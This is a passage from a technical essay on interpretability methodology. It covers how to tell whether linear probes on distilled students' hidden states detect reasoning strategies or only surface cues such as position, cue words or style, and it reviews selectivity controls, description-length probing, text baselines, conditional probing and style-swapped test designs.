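Mean selectivity against the within-position control is 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Against the origin control it is 0.221 and 0.197. Probes score higher on the origin control because position fully determines its labels, so a probe that located every state perfectly would reach an AUROC of 1. Real success depends only loosely on position, which limits the score a probe can reach on the within-position control. The within-position control is therefore the better measure of how much position contributed to the real score, which was about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance.

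Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but not every result is convincing. For Qwen on questions about causal judgement, selectivity was 0.042, but the real probe's AUROC was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds, so the probe may detect nothing.

Shuffling within positions breaks the link between the label and everything other than position. A state at a freshly computed number may recover the answer more often than a state at "the", and states from easy questions may do so more often than states from hard ones. A probe that used only these differences would still beat the control. The results therefore rule out position as the main explanation, but not token type or question difficulty.

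The same design would suit a distilled student. If the teacher's traces tend to start with planning and end with checking, position alone partly predicts whether a sentence is a plan or a check. Training a probe on category labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position would measure how accurately it can predict the category from position alone.

### A selective probe that reads two words

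High selectivity does not show that a probe has found a strategy. Suppose half of a teacher's sentences are backtracking and half are deduction. The teacher opens 95% of its backtracking sentences with "Wait" and 5% with "Therefore", and the proportions are reversed for deduction. The student's hidden state at the first word is a single number, +1 for "Wait" and −1 for "Therefore". A probe that labels +1 as backtracking and −1 as deduction is right 95% of the time.

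For a control task, the experimenter gives each problem a random label and tests whether the probe can predict it from other sentences in the same problems. Every problem contains as many sentences that open with "Wait" as with "Therefore", so +1 and −1 contain no information about the problem. The probe scores 50% on this task and 95% on the real one, so its selectivity is 45 points. That is the highest value possible for a probe with 95% accuracy, even though this probe detects only two words. A probe that tracked backtracking in any wording, with the same accuracy and no information about the problem, would also have a selectivity of 45 points.

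Random labels test whether a probe can learn an arbitrary assignment. They don't test whether it relies on a real regularity in the teacher's text, such as the link between "Wait" and backtracking, which the probe applies correctly to new sentences. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong when a surface cue occurs with the property.

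The perfect probe on Qwen3-14B is an example of the same point with real data. If Sahoo and colleagues had given each problem a random label, the control probe would have scored about 33.3% on held-out problems. Selectivity would have been 66.7 points, the maximum for three equally common categories, even if the original probe only recognised which dataset each problem came from.

### Few cue words and thousands of dimensions

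The experimenter might try to detect the two-word probe by giving random labels to the cue words instead. There are only four ways to assign two categories to two words, and the one-number probe can learn each perfectly, so its control score is 100% and its selectivity is −5 points.

A probe that tracked the strategy would also fail this test, so failing it doesn't show that a probe reads only wording. Real hidden states at "Wait" and "Therefore" differ in many ways because the network has processed different words. A linear probe trained on random labels for these words can use those differences, whatever else the states contain. Selectivity is therefore near zero or negative for every probe on this student.

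The problem extends to longer lists of cue words. Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the average hidden states at $k$ cue words, each with $d$ numbers. If these vectors are linearly independent, which is possible whenever $k \le d$, then for any choice of targets $t_1, \dots, t_k$ there is a weight vector $w$ with

$$w^\top v_i = t_i \qquad \text{for every } i.$$

Any labelling the experimenter might draw amounts to setting each $t_i$ to +1 or −1. If the states at each word lie close enough to that word's average, the probe will also label new traces correctly. A hidden state in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe has far more weights than the 50 labels it must fit for a list of 50 cue words.

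Belinkov notes that in early results, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low selectivity. Those results come from labels on tens of thousands of different words, whose states in ELMo have 1,024 numbers each. A linear probe couldn't store all those labels, but it can easily store 50 labels.

When a probe has only two categories to distinguish, restricting the rank of its weight matrix doesn't help, because the prediction depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, which is already a single direction. Weight decay might help, but even a heavily penalised probe may learn cue words if they are easy to separate.

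A better control for a known cue, like the within-position control, shuffles the real labels within a group, in this case among states at the same cue word. In the example, 95% of sentences that open with "Wait" still count as backtracking after the shuffle, so the two-word probe scores about 95% on both the real and control tasks, and its selectivity is zero. A probe that also used the strategy and reached 99% on the real labels would have a selectivity of 4 points.

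With few examples, a probe with thousands of parameters will also fit noise in the shuffled labels. This lowers its control score and makes selectivity look better than it is, so the experimenter should also compare the real probe's score with the 95% that the two words alone give. If "Wait" always meant backtracking, shuffling labels among the "Wait" examples would change nothing, and no probe could have positive selectivity. The method also controls only for cues the experimenter listed.

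### Should a probe be weak?

Some researchers reject the idea of penalising a probe for its ability to memorise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the category $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

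$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the category before seeing the hidden state, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the hidden states encode the category or the probe has learned the task.

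Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly. The best possible solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word did not appear there. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to prefer such probes, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

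The argument is correct if the goal is to measure information, but that is the wrong goal when studying a distilled student. Hidden states cannot add information to the text, and Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, they lose none either. A perfect probe would therefore tell us only about the text, not the model. Given enough training data, a powerful probe could in effect reconstruct a teacher's trace from the student's hidden states and do the classification itself. Limiting the probe makes the result depend on how easily the category can be read from the student's layers. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this other goal, which they call ease of extraction, and say the field needs a rigorous definition of it.

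Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between what the hidden states contain and what the probe has learned. They write the probe's loss as

$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of categories given the hidden state, and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from it. A low loss can result from informative hidden states or from a probe that comes close to the true distribution. They then argue that control tasks are about as accurate a way to choose a probe as the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues propose, which keeps the real labels and compares the hidden states with a poorer input, such as a fixed vector for each word.

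Part of this derivation assumes that the hidden states are independent of the random labels. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because they depend on the word, which can be read from the hidden state. For one fixed set of hidden states, the missing term is the same for every probe, so it doesn't affect which probe is best. The term may differ between layers or between students, so the argument is less secure for those comparisons. The experimental support is also weaker than the paper suggests. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and one on loss, correlated about as weakly.

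Making a probe as simple as possible can limit it to detecting individual words. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that very simple probes for parts of speech do best on one-hot vectors, which record only which word is present. They do worse on hidden states from BERT, a widely used language model, because the word itself is the strongest clue and a simple probe can use little else. A very simple probe on a distilled student may therefore be especially likely to rely on the word "Wait". *Pareto Probing* recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities instead of at a single level. One of its measures of complexity is how well a probe can fit shuffled labels on its own training data.

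Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where selectivity and another test gave conflicting results. They placed 200 trainable vectors before the input of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had the frozen model predict the label as its next token, instead of training a classifier on hidden states.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
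|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Yet on a GPT-2 with random weights it barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns little of the task on its own. Li and colleagues also ran the random tags on the untrained network, where prompting's accuracy was 7.66%, down from 74.48% on the trained one. A control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. This is consistent with results on ELMo, where the same linear probe had a control score of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second.

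Prompting may instead have failed on the untrained network because its trainable vectors act through the model's own layers. Li and colleagues suggest that random weights in those layers may prevent prompting from learning anything. If so, the low score is not good evidence that prompting learns little on its own. The result still makes comparing selectivity between two students risky. If distillation made individual words harder to read from the hidden states, the control score would fall and selectivity would rise, even if the category were no easier to read.

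### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring the effort behind a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The score is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels, which is smaller when the hidden states make the labels easy to predict.

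In the version that is easiest to compute, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. She sends the first block without a probe, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ categories. Both then train the same probe on all labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

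where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. In an invented example with 1,000 labels and two categories, the first 100 labels cost 100 bits. If a probe trained on these already gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the remaining 900 cost 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 500 labels and only then reaches 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but one needed much more data to get there.

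An alternative, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[C(\theta)\big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Here $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to send all the labels when Bob already has a probe with weights $\theta$. As in the online code, each label takes $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives it. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$. The more precisely the weights must differ from what Bob expects under $\alpha$, the more bits they take to send. *Pareto Probing* objects that the result depends on the choice of $\alpha$, which an experimenter can adjust to favour some probes. The online code avoids this choice, though it still depends on the kind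 of probe and how one trains it.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context enters, accuracy was 93.7% for real tags and 96.3% for random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the description length, measured with a variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length therefore distinguishes a real regularity from memorisation more reliably than accuracy does, and it doesn't require a search for the right probe size.

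For reasoning categories, however, a cue word is also a real regularity. In the two-word example, a probe needs only a few sentences to learn that +1 goes with backtracking, and the remaining labels then take about 0.29 bits each to encode. The labels could need a longer code for a student that represented backtracking in any wording, but less clearly, than for one that represented only the word "Wait".

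## How much of the category can be predicted from the text alone?

The link between "Wait" and backtracking is a real regularity in the teacher's writing, so most controls with random labels don't account for it. An experimenter can measure how well such regularities predict the category by training a second classifier on the text alone, without the student model. If this text-only baseline predicts the category as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the student's hidden states hold anything more than the wording.

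### Word counts, TF-IDF and embeddings

The simplest baseline is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores the order. TF-IDF gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the weight of word $w$ in text $s$ is

$$n_{w,s}\,\log\frac{N}{N_w},$$

where $n_{w,s}$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $s$, $N$ is the number of texts, and $N_w$ is the number of texts that contain $w$. In a collection of 1,000 sentences, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero. If "suffices" occurs in 20 of them, each occurrence gets $\log 50$, or about 3.9. A logistic regression then predicts the category from these weights. It is as simple as a linear probe, and only the input differs.

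Some baselines also count pairs of neighbouring words, which captures a little of the word order. Others use sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes from the text. Two paraphrases can have similar embeddings even if they share no words.

Word counts predict some labels less well than a language model's activations do. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF separated positive from negative sentiment with an AUROC of 0.83, while a classifier on the activations reached 0.97. The paper attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning is lost when the words are counted separately.

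The comparison is fair only if both classifiers are trained on the same examples. The same paper reports that the AUROC of TF-IDF for detecting toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,082. A word-count classifier must learn from the labelled examples which words matter, whereas a probe starts from features the network learned in pretraining. Giving the baseline fewer examples therefore inflates the probe's advantage.

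Both classifiers also need the same split into training and test data and, as far as possible, the same stretch of text. If the baseline receives one sentence while the hidden state depends on the whole trace up to that sentence, part of the difference in performance comes from the extra text. Scoring 40 layers on the test data and reporting the best also favors the probe, because it gets 40 attempts and the baseline gets one. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, avoids this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data.

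### Eight operations in mathematical traces

Jeong and colleagues ran the most detailed set of text controls on reasoning categories. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B solve problems from two collections of mathematical and theorem-based questions, and kept 500 to 700 correct traces for each model on each collection. GPT-5 labelled eight operations in these traces: extraction of given facts, direct mapping into symbols, decomposition, recall, deduction, algebraic manipulation, arithmetic computation and final answer. They ran the probes on each model's own traces, so no teacher or distillation was involved.

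GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 76.2% of 84 sampled spans. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.715, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The three annotators who judged each span were unanimous on only 50 of the 84. A classifier that matches GPT-5's labels more often than people do is probably reproducing some of GPT-5's labelling tendencies.

Jeong and colleagues compared position, text, and hidden states as classifier inputs. The position classifier received only a span's location in the trace, given as one of 50 equal intervals. For text, they trained one classifier on bag-of-words features and one on TF-IDF, and reported the better of the two. For hidden states, they averaged over the tokens in a span. The scores are AUROC averaged over the eight operations, each tested against the other seven.

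| Model | Position | Text | Hidden states | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 | 0.041 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 | 0.097 |

For Qwen3-8B, the text classifier puts a random pair of spans in the wrong order 15.1% of the time, and the hidden-state probe does so 6.3% of the time. The probe is substantially better, but text alone achieves about 80% of the probe's gain over chance for this model, and about 90% for Qwen2.5-7B. A reader who saw only the probe's score of 0.937 for Qwen3-8B would greatly overestimate how much of it needs an explanation inside the network.

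The gain also varies by operation. For decomposition, the text classifier slightly outperformed the hidden states on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is stricter than AUROC when positive examples are rare. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases models use to introduce a decomposition. This is discouraging for studies of distilled students, because decomposition is closer than arithmetic to what people mean by a strategy.

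Limited training data may be one reason the text classifier did not score higher. Jeong and colleagues used at most 300 training spans per operation, although the traces of Qwen3-8B contained 2,172 algebraic manipulations and 3,331 arithmetic computations. In the toxicity experiment, more labels raised the TF-IDF score by 0.068, which is not far below the gap of 0.088 here. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but a text classifier trained on all available spans might have closed part of that gap.

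The other difference is how much text each method draws on. The text classifier received only the words of the span, while a hidden state in the span also depends on the question and every earlier step. Position accounts for some of this extra context, but the comparison tests position and text separately against the hidden states. A stronger baseline would combine the words of the span, its position and the words of the preceding step.

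There are also reasons to think the gap is real. The per-operation scores for the middle layers of Qwen3-8B (10 to 30) average about 0.966, so the gain there may be larger than the table suggests. Probes from Qwen3-8B also transferred without retraining to two other question sets, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, with AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.948. Those scores can't come from recognising the original datasets, which could have helped the probe on LogiQA, ARC and αNLI. Only 14 of the 608 questions for Qwen3-8B occurred in both the training and test data, so this overlap is unlikely to matter much.

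Position in the trace explains little of what remains. When Jeong and colleagues scored the Qwen3-8B probe separately within each fifth of the trace, its AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973.

### Similar words, different operations

An average over all spans can hide the cases in which wording and operation disagree. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for such cases among the test spans. For each span $A$ with operation $c$, they chose a span $B$ with similar words but a different operation, and a span $C$ with different words but the same operation. They measured the similarity of words by the cosine between word counts. With $s_c$ for the probe's score for operation $c$, they computed

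$$\Delta_A = |s_c(A) - s_c(B)| - |s_c(A) - s_c(C)|.$$

If $A$ scores 3, $B$ scores 0.5 and $C$ scores 2.2, then $\Delta_A = 2.5 - 0.8 = 1.7$. A positive value means the probe places $A$ closer to the span with the same operation than to the span with similar words.

The median was positive for all eight operations. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for extraction, direct mapping, decomposition, deduction and final answer, but included zero for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic computation. The interval for direct mapping, 0.03 to 1.53, only just excluded zero.

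This rules out a probe that relies on overall vocabulary similarity, but not one that relies on a few cue words. "Therefore $n$ is even" and "Suppose $n$ is even" share three of their four words, so their cosine similarity is 0.75. A probe that depended only on the first word would still separate them and pass the test.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how well the probe works when cue words are misleading. They listed the 5% of words most strongly associated with each operation in the training spans, then scored the probe on test spans that contained words from a competing operation's list. The AUROC was 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. The weakest result was 0.753, for direct mapping in Qwen2.5-7B.

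A competing cue was clearly not enough to mislead the probe. However, a span that contains "recall" may also contain "therefore", and the probe may have given the second word more weight. The test would be more convincing with a text-only score on the same spans. If a classifier using only word counts also reached 0.9, the competing cues would be too weak for the test to be informative, but if it dropped to 0.6, the probe's 0.919 would be impressive.

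Numbers and symbols are another possible cue. Among 49 test spans in which 50% to 75% of the tokens were digits or mathematical notation, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.917 over the five operations with enough examples. It was weakest on arithmetic computation, at 0.816, where one would expect the density of digits to help most.

### What the hidden state at "the" depends on

Words such as "the", "is" and "so" occur in every operation. Jeong and colleagues compared hidden states at such words in two operations, for example deduction and decomposition. The two groups were mixed in early layers, separated along the probe's directions in middle and later layers, and became more mixed again in the final layer.

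These differences must have reached "the" from other positions through attention, so the category signal is not tied to the identity of the current word. The signal could still come from cue words, because attention can copy "Therefore" from the start of the sentence to the "the" that follows. Copying one cue word to all its neighbours would also explain a related finding, that the signal is concentrated on a few tokens in early layers and spread more evenly over the span in middle layers.

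To test how much the earlier text contributes, Jeong and colleagues kept the trace fixed and blocked attention from the first token of a step to the 30 tokens before it. The hidden state at that token became less aligned with the direction of the step's operation, with an average change of −0.436. The decrease was significant for five of the eight operations, but not for deduction, decomposition and algebraic manipulation, which are among the most relevant to strategy. Blocking a random earlier stretch generally had a smaller effect, although this control covered far fewer examples.

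They repeated the procedure on *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, with labels such as question, response and speculation, and found no average decrease. They take this as evidence that the dependence on context is specific to reasoning. The comparison is weak because the probe for these labels reached an AUROC of only 0.665 at its best layer, which left little alignment for the intervention to remove.

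If the hidden state at the start of a step depends on the preceding 30 tokens, as the masking result suggests, the probe has access to evidence outside the span that the text classifier lacked. Reasoning steps tend to follow each other in regular orders. After recalling a formula, for example, a model often substitutes values into it. A text classifier might therefore be able to predict a step's category from the words of the previous step, without any model of reasoning.

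### Queries written to mislead

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, scored their text baselines on the misleading examples as well as the ordinary ones. They studied requests to an AI assistant rather than reasoning traces. Each request has three binary labels, which combine to give eight classes: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it calls for a change in the world, such as making a booking.

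The researchers trained linear probes and text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. No family of related requests was split across the training, validation and test data. Half the training requests came in these families, each containing one request of each class on the same scenario, so the topic could not predict the class in that half. The earlier experiment on Qwen3-14B lacked this feature.

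For the misleading set, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording suggests the wrong value for one of the three labels. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the candidate requests without seeing the intended labels. The researchers fixed the final set of 220 requests before scoring any classifier. In the table, a prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

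| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On the misleading requests, the probe's lead over the bag-of-words classifier grew from about 11 percentage points to about 22. Misleading wording hurt the text classifiers more than the probe, which suggests that the hidden states contain information these classifiers miss. But the probe also lost a third of its accuracy, so it still depended considerably on wording. Probes on three other models gave similar results, with accuracies of 58.18% to 62.27% on the misleading requests.

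The planted cues explain only part of the drop. The Llama probe got 87 of the 220 requests wrong. In 46 of these, it failed on the label that the wording was meant to disguise, but in the other 41 it got that label right and failed on a different one. This suggests that the misleading requests were unusual in other ways too, perhaps because a different model wrote them. Testing the probe on ordinary requests written by that model would show how much the change of writer matters.

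The definition of a label also affects what its scores mean. For the label on changing the world, Choo and colleagues count only the explicit verbs in the request, so "Find a hotel" is a request for information even if the user plainly intends to book. The probe's accuracy on misleading requests was highest for this label, at 97.26%. Since the label is defined by wording, this is evidence that the hidden states distinguish verbs well, not that they track anything beyond the wording. On the label for processing, which depends less directly on particular words, the probe reached 67.14% and the bag-of-words classifier 44.29%, where guessing would give about 50%.

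### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can give the wrong answer when the two rely on different evidence. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training one classifier on the baseline features alone and another on the baseline features together with the hidden state. With $B$ for the baseline features, $\phi(X)$ for the hidden state and $\mathbf{0}$ for a vector of zeros that takes its place, they measure

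$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]).$$

If performance is the negative of the classifier's average loss, this difference estimates the usable information that the hidden state adds:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X)).$$

Here $Y$ is the category, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier in a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as linear classifiers, can reach with the given inputs.

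In the two-word example, the opening word matches the category in 95% of sentences. Suppose the student's hidden state is a single number that records only the exceptions: +1 for backtracking that opens with "Therefore", −1 for deduction that opens with "Wait", and 0 for every other sentence.

| Input to a linear classifier | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 95% | 0.286 bits |
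| Hidden state | 52.5% | 0.95 bits |
| Both | 100% | 0 bits |

From the hidden state alone, a classifier can correctly label the 5% of sentences where the opening word is misleading, but it has to guess on the rest, so its accuracy is 52.5%. Subtracting the opening word's 95% accuracy gives −42.5 percentage points, which looks like a clear failure. Conditional probing instead measures how much the hidden state adds to the opening word. Accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, a gain of 5 points, or 0.286 bits, which is all the uncertainty that the opening word left. This student's hidden state distinguishes backtracking from deduction exactly where the opening word is misleading. If it had only recorded the opening word, both measures would have been zero.

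Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, whose first layer had seemed better than its second for predicting parts of speech. Subtracting the score for word vectors without context left 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the first layer's apparent advantage came from information about the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

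For a distilled student, $B$ could contain the TF-IDF weights of the span, its position, and the words of the question and the preceding step. With thousands of such features and only a few thousand labelled spans, the combined classifier may overfit and hide real information that the hidden states add. A practical alternative is to use the text classifier's predicted probabilities on examples it was not trained on. The result always depends on what $B$ contains. If $B$ is a bag of words, a positive result may come from word order alone.

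### A strong reader of the same text

GPT-5 labelled the eight operations from the text of the full solution, so it is also a text-only classifier, and it would presumably reproduce most of its labels if it labelled the same solutions again. The score of 0.849 measures how well word counts from a span predict the label, and the text contains much more information than those counts. The hidden-state score of 0.937 shows that the model's states reflect more than word counts, such as word order and earlier steps, but not that they contain anything a good reader couldn't get from the text.

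Hidden states add no information to the text, so no experiment could find information in them that the text lacks. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt and colleagues instead use probing to measure how much easier a network makes a property to extract.

On that view, the gain over word counts reflects the student's ability to read mathematical prose, but any network with that ability would show a similar gain, whether or not it learned from the teacher. A more demanding baseline would therefore be another trained network. For instance, the same kind of probe could be trained with the same labels on an unrelated language model's hidden states for the same text. If the unrelated model scored as high as the student, the category would be something that competent models generally extract from such text.

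A strong-reader baseline needs training on the same labels as the probe, and asking a language model for the category can't replace that training. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests, it got all three labels right for 68.04% of them, compared with 83.26% for the bag of words.

Another experiment on the eight operations is ambiguous in the same way. Jeong and colleagues tested their probes on steps that contained factual errors and got an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.971 on sound steps from the same traces. The hidden states may track a step's function separately from its correctness. But a classifier of surface form would also do well on the incorrect steps, because "10 − 3 = 6" looks as much like arithmetic as "10 − 3 = 7".

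Hidden states can outperform a text baseline even when the property being measured is style. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had a model answer the same prompt 30 times and looked for the main directions in which its hidden states varied. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of these directions matched a stylistic dimension that human annotators had asked for, such as formality. When applied to sentence embeddings of the answers, the same procedure reached 38.4% and mostly found differences in length and vocabulary. The method uses no labels, so it measures which differences are largest, not which ones a probe could decode. Still, a student's hidden states may well beat word counts at predicting a reasoning category because they represent the teacher's style better.

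### Inside the trace or before it

Where the experimenter takes the hidden state determines which text can influence it, and so which baseline is appropriate.

| Position of the hidden state | Text that can influence it | Matching baseline |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | The question | A classifier on the question |
| Last token before a step | The question and the trace so far | A classifier on the same text and the position |
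| Within the step | All of this and the step's own words so far | A classifier on all of this |

At the end of the question, the student has not yet processed any of the trace, so its hidden state can't reflect "Wait", numbered blocks or phrases the teacher uses often. It can still reflect the question's topic, which may predict the category. Suppose a teacher splits into cases on 80% of problems about even and odd numbers and 20% of problems about inequalities, and works backwards on the rest. With equally many problems of each type, a classifier that only recognises the topic is right 80% of the time. If a probe at the end of the question also scores 80%, that score is no evidence that it reads strategy.

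There is also a ceiling on such a probe. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the teacher splits question $x$ into cases, no classifier that receives only the question can expect a higher accuracy than

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p(x),\,1-p(x))\big].$$

The hidden state at the end of the question depends only on the question's text, so the same limit applies to the probe. In the example, the limit is 80%, provided that the topic is the only part of the question that affects the teacher's choice.

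*Why2Speak* compared probes on hidden states from before and after the written reasoning with a TF-IDF classifier that received only the prompt. The probes beat the classifier modestly before the reasoning and by a wide margin after it. The paper concludes that the model comes to represent additional information about its decision while reasoning. That is plausible, but the later hidden states also depend on the written reasoning, which the classifier did not receive. If the model had written "so I should not intervene", a classifier using word counts from the reasoning might have done just as well as the later probe. The later probe needs a baseline that also receives the written reasoning.

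Probing the hidden state at the last token before a step is useful because that state doesn't yet depend on the step's own words, so the probe can't use them to predict the step's category. The probe can still use the usual order of steps, so the baseline should also receive the preceding text.

Another way to control for topic is to collect one trace of each kind for every problem. A question-only classifier then scores 50%, and so does any probe at the end of the question, because the hidden state there is the same for both traces. If a probe within the trace scores higher, topic can't be the reason.

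## What happens when style is matched or swapped?

If every problem has one trace of each kind, a probe can't tell the traces apart by topic, but it can still do so by layout. Separating strategy from style requires texts in which the two vary independently. The simplest two-by-two design gives every problem four versions, one for each combination of strategy and style. For the proof that $n^2+n$ is even, the four versions might read as follows.

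| | Numbered blocks | Continuous prose |
|---|---|---|
| Splits into cases | "Case 1: $n$ is even. Both terms are even. Case 2: $n$ is odd. Both terms are odd. The sum is even each time." | "An even $n$ makes both terms even, an odd $n$ makes both odd, and either way the sum is even." |
| Works backwards | "Goal: $n(n+1)$ is even. Step 1: One even factor is enough. Step 2: One of two consecutive numbers is even." | "We want $n(n+1)$ to be even. For this it suffices that one factor is even, and one of any two consecutive numbers is." |

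The teacher usually writes cases in blocks and backward proofs in prose. The other two versions are style-swapped texts, whose style points to the wrong category. They show whether strategy or style influences the probe more. Two versions in the same column are style-matched texts, which show whether the probe can still tell the strategies apart without help from style.

### The strategy-following rate

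The strategy-following rate is the share of swapped texts that the probe assigns to the category of their strategy:

$$\text{strategy-following rate} = \frac{\text{swapped texts classified by strategy}}{\text{all swapped texts}}.$$

In an invented example, an experimenter fits a probe on the teacher's ordinary traces, then applies it unchanged to four versions of 200 new problems.

| Version | Classified as "cases" | Classified as "backwards" |
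|---|---|---|
| Cases in blocks | 190 | 10 |
| Cases in prose | 60 | 140 |
| Backwards in blocks | 140 | 60 |
| Backwards in prose | 10 | 190 |

The probe classifies 95% of the usual versions correctly. On the 400 swapped texts, its prediction matches the strategy 120 times, or 30%. With the same 5% error rate, a probe that detected only style would match the strategy on 5% of the swapped texts, and one that detected only strategy would match it on 95%.

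The rate of 30% does not mean that this probe ignores strategy. Suppose its score is a sum of a strategy term, a style term and random noise,

$$\text{score} = a\,s + b\,t + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is +1 for cases and −1 for backwards, $t$ is +1 for blocks and −1 for prose, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An accuracy of 95% on the usual versions requires $a+b \approx 1.64$, and a rate of 30% on the swapped ones requires $a-b \approx -0.52$. This gives $a \approx 0.56$ and $b \approx 1.08$, so style counts about twice as much as strategy.

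On style-matched texts, the same probe is only 62.5% accurate because the style term shifts every score in a column in the same direction, putting many on the wrong side of the cut-off. But the shift does not change the order of the scores, and the AUROC within a column would be about 0.79. Reporting only accuracy on matched texts would underestimate how well the probe separates the strategies.

The rate can also mislead when the probe is biased toward one answer. If it labeled every unfamiliar text "backwards", it would score 0% on proofs by cases in prose and 100% on backward proofs in blocks. The average of 50% would look like a mixture of strategy and style, so the two combinations need separate figures. With more than two categories, the probe can also assign one that matches neither the strategy nor the style, so the share of texts classified by style needs its own figure too.

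A low rate is a result about this probe, which was fitted on traces where either strategy or style was enough to predict the category. Testing whether the student's hidden states carry strategy independently of style requires a new probe. The experimenter can train it on all four cells, where style no longer predicts the category, and score it on held-out problems. A stricter test is to train it only on prose and test it only on blocks, so that it can't learn a separate rule for each style.

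### Prompts that look like tests

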